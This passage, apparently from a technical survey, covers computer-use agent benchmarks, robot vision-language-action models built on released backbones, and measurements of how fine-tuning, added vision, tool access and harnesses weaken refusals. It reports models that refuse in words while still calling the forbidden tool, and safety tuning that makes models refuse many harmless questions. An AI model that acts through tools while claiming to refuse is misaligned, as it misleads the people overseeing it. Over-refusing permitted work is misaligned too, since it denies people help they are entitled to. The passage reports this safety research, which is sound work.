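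Adding a tool can also make an agent worse. *Qwen-CUA* tested two Qwen models with and without a command line on MyPCBench, a set of tasks that draw on a simulated user's files and accounts. The command line cut the number of turns by about 23%, but the success rate fell from 51.6% to 41.8% for Qwen3.7 and from 58.7% to 55.1% for Qwen-CUA. The models sometimes switched to the command line when they should have used the screen.

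Yang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that simply adding a code tool degrades an agent trained on clicking. With the tool added, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell by about two points, but Qwen3.5-27B's barely changed and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's rose by 3.6. On a separate set of Windows tasks, their figures imply that Qwen3.5-27B scored 40.8% with the screen alone and 56.4% with code, before any extra training.

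In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits from code on 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that don't need the internet. They compared three setups without training the models. The first allowed only screen actions, the second added a shell, and the third let the model decide when it needs a new screenshot and write programs that mix clicks with shell commands. The table gives partial scores.

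| Model | Screen only | With shell | With programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |

More than half of each gain came from the shell. The two models that were weakest with the screen alone gained the most, presumably because the shell let them avoid their weakest skill. A low score in a screen-only test is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the work.

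Training can also upset the balance between clicking and running code. When Yang and colleagues applied an ordinary reinforcement learning method to OS-Helix-27B, the share of actions that ran code rose from 27.9% to 40.0%, and the success rate fell by 2.3 points. A program contains many more tokens than a click, so code dominated the updates. Giving every step equal weight kept the share of code near its old level and raised the success rate by 3.7 points.

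### The best results in 2026

On 7 August 2026, the highest official score on OSWorld-Verified was 90.2%, from a system by Intelligence Indeed that can also run code. Among single models limited to the screen, the closed Claude Fable 5 led with 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4%. The best such model with downloadable weights was Holo3-35B-A3B, at 80.4%, and Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%. The Qwen team reports 86.2% for Qwen-CUA from its own run.

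These differences are now hard to interpret because the leading scores are close to the share of tasks in which Epoch AI found no serious error, roughly 90%. XLANG Lab may have corrected some of the errors since.

OSWorld 2.0 separates the models better. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured the following results with their full harness.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
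| GPT-6 Astra | 46.3 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 70.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.9 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.8 | 57.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.0 | 59.2 |

The open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 finished about half as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra. With 82 tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the lower four could easily change. The gap between full and partial scores suggests that agents often do most of a task but miss a requirement. In its abstract, *OSWorld 2.0* attributes failures more to losing track of constraints, guessing instead of asking the user, and skipping checks than to clicking or coding.

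### Accurate clicks and failed tasks

Grounding scores poorly predict success on whole tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 87.0% on the grounding test ScreenSpot-V2, and the much smaller OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B scored 88.5%. On OSWorld-G, which uses screens from the same environment as OSWorld, they scored 46.5% and 45.7%. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 3.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks and OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B completed 23.1%.

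Completing a task also takes more than choosing good individual actions. On recorded Windows and macOS tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose an acceptable next action 67.0% of the time, but recognised that it should stop only 50.5% of the time. Errors also build up during a live task, as they do with other tool calls. Grounding tests can identify a model that can't operate a screen, but they don't test planning or error recovery.

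### Step budgets and repeated attempts

Comparisons between agents also depend on the number of steps allowed. OpenCUA-72B scored 39.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 31.2% with 15 steps, but the gap narrowed to 44.9% against 43.9% with 50. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps helped neither much, partly because the agents often repeated mistakes instead of recovering from them.

The amount of work in a step varies. Qwen-CUA performs one action per turn, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can perform several. In the OpenGCUA experiments, GPT-6 Astra needed 102.1 steps per task with the screen alone and 33.5 with the full harness, but generated about the same number of tokens in both setups. Evaluators should therefore report tokens and time as well as steps.

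Repeated attempts raise the scores further. OpenCUA-72B solved 45.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 53.2% in at least one of three attempts. With repeated attempts, OS-Helix-27B-RL's score rose from 66.4% to 76.4%. A user who can check the result and restart the task would get closer to the higher scores.

### Familiar applications

An agent could do well on OSWorld by learning the menus of its few applications. Yang and colleagues tested whether their agent did this by removing all training samples from the nine OSWorld application areas, which cut their desktop data from about 31,000 samples to 17,000. Success fell only from 62.8% to 62.3%. The benefit of their added training evidently didn't depend on samples from those applications, although Qwen3.5 may have learned about them before that training.

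The Windows results are less encouraging. Training on demonstrations raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 16.3 points on OSWorld-Verified but by only 1.5 on WindowsAgentArena, from 56.4% to 58.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised the WindowsAgentArena score to 63.9%. The removal test still used Ubuntu and the same kinds of tasks, so the agent may have learned habits that suit that environment rather than particular menus.

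When H Company released Holo3, it wrote that the agent handles known interfaces well and that the company's next goal was for it to learn new, custom-built business software. A release test could measure this ability by including an application written for the test, which no model could have seen in training.

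## Making a released model control a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a released model that accepts images and train it further on demonstrations, many of them recordings of people steering robots by remote control. A robot arm needs several precise numbers at once, often many times a second, while a computer-use agent can output one click and wait for the next screenshot.

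### Movements as tokens

One method codes each movement as tokens, so the language model produces it in the same way as words. Google's closed model RT-2 did this in 2023, and the open model OpenVLA adapted the method. An OpenVLA command has seven numbers. Six give the change in the gripper's position and rotation, and the seventh opens or closes it. As *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains, the software takes each number's range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data and divides it into 256 equal bins. A value a in a range from q₁ to q₉₉ goes into bin

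k = ⌊256 · (a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁)⌋

Values beyond either end go into the first or last bin. The table works through one command, with invented ranges.

| Number | Range | Command | Bin | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −30 to 30 mm | 10.0 mm | 170 | 9.96 mm |
| Sideways | −30 to 30 mm | −4.0 mm | 110 | −4.10 mm |
| Up | −30 to 30 mm | −16.0 mm | 59 | −16.05 mm |
| Roll | −8° to 8° | 0.4° | 134 | 0.41° |
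| Pitch | −8° to 8° | −1.3° | 107 | −1.28° |
| Yaw | −8° to 8° | 6.2° | 227 | 6.22° |
| Gripper opening | 0 to 1 | 1 | 255 | 0.998 |

Each token the model writes stands for one bin, and the robot's software converts it to the value at the middle of that bin. With these ranges, rounding shifts the gripper by at most 0.12 mm along each axis. Setting the ranges by percentiles keeps the bins narrow. If one extreme recording stretched the range to 300 mm either way, each bin would cover 2.3 mm.

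The new tokens also need a place in the vocabulary. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), Llama 2's tokenizer reserves only 100 slots for new tokens, so the developers overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

### A separate action module

Writing seven tokens takes seven passes through a large language model, which is slow. Many newer robot models instead generate movements with a smaller network, called an action expert, that reads the backbone's internal vectors through attention. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a backbone of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million, which produces 50 movements at a time.

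Most action experts use flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded series of movements a with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)·a + t·ε

The expert takes the mixture z, the value of t and the backbone's vectors as input, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the movements to the noise. To generate movements, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves back to t = 0 in a few steps (five in π0.7). The method suits demonstrations in which people do the same job in different ways, because a network that predicted the average movement might steer between two good grasps and miss both.

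The backbone can still be trained when a model has a separate expert. Ai and colleagues stop the expert's error signal from reaching the backbone, but train the backbone itself to predict movements coded as tokens.

### OpenVLA

The survey *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls OpenVLA the first fully open vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers started from Prismatic-7B, which joins Llama 2 7B to two vision encoders. They trained it for 27 passes over 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 datasets from many kinds of robot. Training took 14 days on 64 A100 processors, or about 21,500 A100-hours.

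The developers compared it with Google's closed RT-2-X and two small models without a language-model backbone, using two real robots. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | Parameters | WidowX arm, 170 trials | Google robot, 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 70.6 | 85.0 |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | 50.6 | 78.3 |
| Octo | 93 million | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| RT-1-X | 35 million | 18.5 | 33.3 |

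OpenVLA's 20-point lead over RT-2-X on the WidowX arm probably overstates the difference between them. Every WidowX demonstration began with a command to stay still, so models trained on them often froze. OpenVLA's developers deleted those commands from their own data but couldn't retrain RT-2-X, which is closed, so they ran it with its second most likely command instead. They think retraining would have worked better. On the Google robot, the gap is within the margin of error. The results still show that an open model could at least roughly match a closed one eight times its size.

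Adapting OpenVLA to another robot takes little compute. Fine-tuning with LoRA took 10 to 15 hours on one A100, and the adapted model succeeded in 68.2% of trials, compared with 69.7% when the developers trained all the weights. Prior robot training makes a bigger difference than the choice of fine-tuning method. On six tabletop tasks with 10 to 150 demonstrations each, OpenVLA averaged 67.2%, while Prismatic, the general model it was built from, averaged 43.4% without OpenVLA's earlier training on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Someone with a new robot therefore does better to start from a released robot model than from a general one.

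### The backbones of later models

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) and *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) name the backbones of several later models. *OpenEAI-Platform* gives a range of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, with most between 2 and 4 billion.

| Robot model | Year | Released backbone |
|---|---|---|
| π0 and π0.5 | 2024 and 2025 | PaliGemma |
| GR00T N1 | 2025 | Eagle-2 |
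| SmolVLA | 2025 | SmolVLM-2 |
| π0.7 | 2026 | Gemma 3 4B |
| OpenEAI-VLA | 2026 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | 2026 | PaliGemma 2 |
| NEO-VLA | 2026 | NEO-2B |

All of these backbones accepted images before anyone trained them on robots, and all are tiny beside the leading open text models.

A language model may not be the best starting point for a robot model. In November 2026 the video company Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter robot model developed from video generation. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2% over 1,200 episodes of the benchmark RoboLab-120, ahead of every open-weight vision-language-action model.

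### What the backbone contributes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, built robot models from nine released backbones, using one recipe that added less than 1% new parameters, and tested them in simulation. They also trained three of the architectures from random weights. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, made a similar comparison with a video generator as the backbone. *AVA-VLA* (2025) includes a test that replaces Llama 2 7B with a language model one-fourteenth its size. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, connected separate image and text encoders to an action module instead of using a shared backbone. Each row of the table compares two versions of the same system, with success rates in per cent.

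| First version | Second version | Test | First | Second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, pretrained | Random weights | SimplerEnv | 48.0 | 15.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PaliGemma, pretrained | Random weights | SimplerEnv | 55.3 | 14.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Video generator, pretrained | Random weights | LIBERO | 97.5 | 71.2 | Yu and colleagues |
| PaliGemma, all weights trained | Vision encoder frozen | SimplerEnv | 55.3 | 13.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
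| PaliGemma, all weights trained | Word embeddings frozen | SimplerEnv | 55.3 | 52.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LIBERO-Long | 90.0 | 89.4 | *AVA-VLA* |
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion | NeoBERT, 0.2 billion | RoboCasa | 55.0 | 55.6 | Sun and colleagues |

Pretraining clearly helps, but starting from random weights removes what the model had learned from images as well as from text, so those runs can't show that language is what matters. The video generator is evidence that the useful knowledge needn't come from a language model. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes of LIBERO's simulated household tasks, Yu and colleagues got 81.1% with Qwen3.5-2B, 80.0% with an image generator and 70.4% with a purely visual encoder. They caution that the three systems also differ in architecture.

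A backbone's general ability is a poor predictor of how well the robot model built on it will perform. On SimplerEnv, Zhang and colleagues got 60.4% with the old 1.7-billion-parameter Kosmos-2 and 44.8% with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. With 96 trials per model, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but there is no sign that larger backbones do better. Question-answering scores did track success on another benchmark, Calvin, although Qwen3-VL-2B did slightly better there than the 30-billion-parameter version. Results were also mixed in *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), which tested three backbones on real robots. Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but only PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt.

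The vision encoder is the part that most needs to change. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict movements from real photographs, then froze its encoder and built a robot model on it. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the first stage updated the encoder, but only to 28.0% when it updated just the language model. Features that suffice for answering questions about a picture evidently leave out details needed to control a gripper. Extra training on questions about robot scenes didn't help. However, *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points from further backbone training designed for robot control, with everything else held constant.

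Sun and colleagues' result suggests that understanding short commands takes very little language ability. Their 417-million-parameter system scored 55.6% on 18 kitchen tasks, against 56.9% for GR00T N1.7 and 54.6% for π0.5, which are seven to nine times as large. But every task appeared in the demonstrations, and only the wording of the instructions, the kitchen layouts and the object positions were new. A large backbone might still be worth using for unfamiliar objects and tasks, which the experiment did not test.

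There is some evidence that preserving a model's general abilities helps it control a robot. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) introduces NEO-VLA, whose backbone processes pixels without a separate vision encoder. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), training the backbone on robot data alone destroyed its ability to understand and write text, and the robot model succeeded in 10.7% of trials when it moved from clean to randomised scenes. Mixing in image and text data preserved nearly all of the general ability and raised success to 69.4%. The extra data may have helped in other ways, but general knowledge seems to matter most when the scene changes.

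### How far the robot model is from the text model

OpenVLA differs greatly from the Llama 2 that Meta tested. Prismatic's developers added image input and trained the model on about a million image and text samples. OpenVLA's developers then trained all the weights on robot commands and replaced part of the vocabulary. After these changes, an evaluator can't assume that any finding about the text model still holds, including findings about what it refuses to do.

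A builder can stay closer to the original model by freezing its backbone. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports strong results with this approach and a newly trained action module. DoNews reports that NEO-VLA scores 90.9% on LIBERO with a frozen backbone and 95.3% with full training. Earlier tests of the frozen backbone's text output would still hold, but they would reveal almost nothing about the robot's movements, because a module added later produces them.

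A released text model's scores are therefore weak evidence about the robots others could build with it. The small or old language models in these experiments already follow simple commands, so a more capable text model probably adds little to low-level control. It could help more as a planner. Ai and colleagues had people guide π0.7, one short spoken instruction at a time, through jobs missing from its robot data, such as loading an air fryer. They then trained a second model on those instructions, and it guided the robot about as well as the people had. That planner used the same architecture as π0.7, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger language model would help.

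### Robot data, speed and unfamiliar scenes

Robot data is scarce. In 2024, the largest sets of demonstrations held between 100,000 and a million examples, while language models train on trillions of tokens. Builders have since pooled larger sets, such as the 2.23 million records from nine public datasets used for NEO-VLA, but new tasks still usually need their own demonstrations. Sun and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations for each of three furniture-assembly tasks, and the best model, GR00T N1.7, then succeeded in 68% of trials. The variety of the data also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

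Slow computation can cause failures by itself. OpenVLA produces about six commands a second on a good consumer graphics card. Compressing its weights to 8 bits slowed it to 1.2 commands a second on the hardware used for the test, and success fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. Compressing them to 4 bits allowed three commands a second, and success was 71.9%. The 4-bit weights are even less precise, so the loss at 8 bits came from the delay.

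Newer models compensate for slow calls by planning several movements in each one. On one workstation, Sun and colleagues measured 103 milliseconds per call for π0.5 and 52 for GR00T N1.7, compared with 118 for OpenVLA. In their tests, the newer models planned 16 movements and carried out eight before using a new camera image. On a robot that makes 25 to 50 movements a second, eight movements take 160 to 320 milliseconds, during which the robot can't react to anything unexpected. Sun and colleagues' own small system takes 6 milliseconds per call, so it could use a new image before every movement, but its success rate was about five points lower when it did.

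Reliability still drops outside the training scenes. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They add that with so much data it is hard to be sure which tasks are new. In one of their best results, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a type of robot for which they had no laundry data. Expert human operators, also using that robot to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

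Benchmark scores can hide the drop. Sun and colleagues cite a model with only 540,000 parameters that scores 95.1% on LIBERO when given a task number instead of an instruction, so a high score there is hardly evidence of general skill. One system in Yu and colleagues' comparison scored 97.0% on LIBERO but 55.3% on LIBERO-Plus. On the newer benchmark RoboDojo, the robot model from *Beyond Data Scaling* ranked sixth with a success rate of 7.6%. To learn what a robot model can do in an unfamiliar building, an evaluator should test it with objects and rooms that weren't in its training data.

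## What retrofits do to refusals and other trained behaviour

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples, mostly typed requests with written answers. A retrofit can introduce requests unlike those examples, such as pictures. It can also involve more training, which may make the model more likely to answer requests it would have refused. If the retrofit lets the model act through tools, refusing means not calling a tool.

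### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 modified versions. Each run took only 200 steps. The table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each of three models answered, with ranges across datasets and random seeds.

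| Model | Original | LoRA on maths or medical questions | LoRA on general or coding instructions | All weights, same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.3–1.4 | 34.0–59.0 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 1.4–3.8 | 23.3–33.7 | 40.6–70.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 0.3–2.8 | 11.1–21.9 | |

The kind of data clearly affects whether refusals survive fine-tuning, but doesn't determine it alone. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems left refusals intact in most models but badly weakened them in OLMo-2-13B. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 26 percentage points, so testing one fine-tuned version doesn't reliably predict how the next will behave.

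Fine-tuning left the models able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and mainly changed how they used that distinction. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal vectors and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It separated the two groups almost perfectly in every version at the last token of the request, but at the last token before the answer it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

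### Vision training and typed requests

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurements of how adding vision affects refusals in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, which introduced the safety dataset VLGuard. They sent the same typed questions, without images, to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to its backbone, Vicuna. Vicuna refused 90.5% of the unsafe questions in the test set XSTest, and LLaVA refused 73.5%. LLaVA's training data contained at least 247 unsafe examples, but retraining without them raised its refusal rate only to 77.5%.

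Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both text and images before adding vision to Llama 2 Chat 7B. The average share of typed harmful requests that the model answered still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, though this average mostly reflects prompts written to get around refusals. On SorryBench, the other text benchmark, the share rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. Some of the change was an improvement, because refusals of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous fell from 68% to 19.6%.

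The modified model answered 96.2% of harmful requests that came with images. Llama 2 can't take images, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and this number mixes the effects of the training and the image.

### Adding an image without changing the weights

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, sent LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful requests that it could answer without looking at an image, with and without a harmless photograph attached. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of these requests with the photograph and 1.9% without it. A blank image had nearly the same effect (56.9%).

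Researchers disagreed at the time about why adding vision made models less safe. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, found three vision models less safe than their backbones and attributed this to forgetting during training. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) attributed the problem to the image input and argued that safety on text stayed largely intact. Both effects are real, since Lee and colleagues measured a large loss of safety on text-only requests, and in LLaVA the image caused a further, larger loss with the weights unchanged.

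An image can also make a model stricter. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmful and harmless requests in 22 model settings. Ten became stricter, seven became looser and five showed no clear change. The most informative comparison is between two versions of LLaVA-1.5 from the VLGuard project. Adding the blank image to harmful text requests lowered the refusal rate from 61.8% to 29.3% in the version trained without safety examples and raised it from 87.2% to 95.4% in the version trained with them. Newer models also varied. Qwen3.8-27B showed no clear shift, while the rate fell from 93.9% to 69.6% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off.

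*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. Zhang and colleagues reject this, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The earlier study used requests that nearly everyone would call harmful, and half of its ten models refused over 90% of them in every condition, which left little room for an image to change the refusal rate.

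Models that refuse less after a retrofit probably still understand the harmful requests. *MMAligner* (2026) tested four open models on harmful requests with images and found that 83% to 98% of the unrefused answers engaged with the harmful intent. Not every new type of input weakens refusals. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that speech models refuse spoken harmful requests about as often as typed ones, although they often miss risks that can only be heard, such as those that depend on who is speaking.

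### Does a frozen backbone refuse requests made in images?

A frozen backbone still refuses the same typed requests as before if its settings are unchanged. It is much less certain whether its refusals extend to images, because most of the models studied had tuned backbones.

InstructBLIP, which has a frozen language model, is a partial exception. *HarmBench* (2024) found that it refused direct requests for egregious acts, although its builders had taken no specific safety measures. Some refusals evidently carry over to image prompts, at least for the bluntest requests. But Zong and colleagues tested InstructBLIP and nine other models on VLGuard, and all ten often answered harmful instructions about harmless pictures or failed to reject harmful pictures.

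Training only the projector could also weaken refusals. Baseten's retrofit showed that a projector can change how a frozen model responds, so one trained only on questions that get an answer might learn to push the model towards answering. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) offers some support. It traces the gap between image and text representations to pretraining, before instruction tuning, and finds that models with a larger gap give more unsafe answers. This is only a correlation, and the paper measured safety after instruction tuning.

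Researchers could answer the question directly by sending a frozen retrofit the same harmful requests as text alone, as text with an unrelated image, and as part of an image.

### Training a model to act

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three open models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or programming. The table gives percentages before and after training.

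| Backbone and task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
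| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |

Refusals fell in only four of the six cases in Hahm and colleagues' figures, although they describe the fall as consistent. On web tasks, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 refused slightly more after training but still completed two to four times as many harmful tasks, presumably because they had become better at using websites. The figures are rough, since another table in the paper shows the trained Llama model refusing none of the harmful web tasks.

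Two of the models refused only about 3% of harmful web tasks before fine-tuning, so they had little refusal behaviour to lose.

### The same request in chat and as a task

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to eight open models under different conditions, without changing the weights. The table shows the percentage of requests that five of the models refused.

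| Model | Ordinary chat | Tools available, told to reply in words | Tools available, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |

A system prompt that described the model as an agent made almost no difference to refusals by itself. Adding the tool descriptions to the context lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the prompt told the model to reply in words. A judge model scored the chat answers, while a program checked for particular function calls in the tool conditions. A model that tried to help but made the call incorrectly might therefore count as having refused, so the real drop could be larger.

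*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools available, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of those requests led to an unsafe call. Command R's figure is low because it rarely called tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool prompts also named specific tools, so some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from wording.

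A model can refuse a request and still act on it in the same conversation. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six models they tested, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. A model would call the tool that retrieves protected records and then refuse the request for them in its final message, so an evaluator who read only that message would count it as a successful refusal.

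The effect is smaller when tools only help a model to look at something. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave multimodal models tools for zooming, tagging, reading text and running code on images. The open models' average rate of failing to refuse rose from 40.7% to 47.7%. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image increased failures as much as a real one, so new visual information was probably not the cause. Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the original request, and repeating it before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%. They also point out that failures rise with the number of tool calls, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that is going to refuse is likely to make fewer calls anyway.

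Whether a model refuses also depends on the form of the answer requested. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models refused 78.0% of harmful requests on one benchmark when asked a question about an image, but only 9.7% when asked to point to something in it. This is relevant to agents that click.

Changing the harness can have a similar effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that running one model inside the science harness DrugAgent raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 percentage points and lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 34 percentage points.

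### Longer contexts and other trained habits

Researchers have studied context extensions less. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that agents' refusal rates shift unpredictably as the context grows. Fixed YaRN scaling could also affect refusals of short prompts, and any added training carries the usual risk of weakening trained behaviour.

Developers train models to admit ignorance as well as to refuse. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the search agent Search-R1 declined to answer fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions, even when the search tool reported no results. This may be because its training never rewarded answering "unknown", but two closed Claude models declined only 3.2%, so the problem can occur without such a reward scheme. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models did worse on tests of truthfulness, bias and toxicity after fine-tuning on tool-use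 data, including the ToolACE dataset. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU didn't fall, so an evaluator who checked only capability would have missed the problem.

### Remedies and their costs

A builder can mix safety examples into the retrofit's training data or train on them afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 Chat with added vision, using safety examples from VLGuard.

| Safety training | Harmful text requests answered | Harmful image requests answered | Harmless questions refused | Average on image tests |
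|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

Mixing fixed the problem for image requests but did little for typed ones. Later training fixed both but made the model refuse most harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The drop in the last column comes almost entirely from one of the three image tests, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. It may therefore reflect refusals or a formatting problem more than lost vision.

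Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B further on about 3,000 safety examples and 5,000 ordinary ones, which took under an hour on two A100 processors. The share of harmful instructions about harmless pictures that the model answered fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. Including the ordinary examples reduced its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions to 19.2%, from 58.4% with the safety examples alone. Text-only safety data barely helped with images, as the model still answered 85.1% of the harmful instructions, so the safety examples need to match the new type of input.

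The title's "(almost) no cost" understates how often the mixed version refuses harmless questions. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on harder borderline questions, it refused 56.8% of the harmless ones as text and 71.9% with a blank image, compared with 20.9% and 4.8% for the version without safety data. Safety tuning can also make reasoning models refuse more harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety-tuned versions of a small model refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

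Safety training can also work on new forms of output, such as pointing. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that safety training raised refusals of harmful pointing requests from 9.7% to 96.5%, and from 4.9% to 68.9% in a subject area left out of the training.

Other repairs need little or no retraining of the backbone:

- Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of a safe model and a capable one in a ratio of 4 to 6, which kept most of the strengths of both.
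- *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trains a LoRA on refusals alone and reports little loss of general ability.
- Liu and colleagues subtract the shift that an image causes in the model's internal vectors. This cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, while its ScienceQA score fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.
- Hahm and colleagues start each of the agent's responses with a short text chosen to encourage refusal of harmful tasks. Refusals rose by an average of 68.3% on web tasks, and performance on harmless tasks fell by 1.8%. Simply starting with "I can't" roughly halved the success rate on harmless tasks.

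Safety instructions in the system prompt take even less work to add, but their effect varies. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, they cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. A harness can also block forbidden calls outright. Cartagena and Teixeira found that this reduced leaks of personal data, although the models still attempted the calls just as often. Like filters, these safeguards work only while whoever runs the model keeps them in place.

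Methods that protect refusals during fine-tuning also depend on the person doing the fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues froze the layers most involved in refusals while adding vision, which preserved safety mainly on text. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends stopping early or training more gently. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 97.7% of task performance. These measures may work less well for refusals. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them in the first eighth of training.

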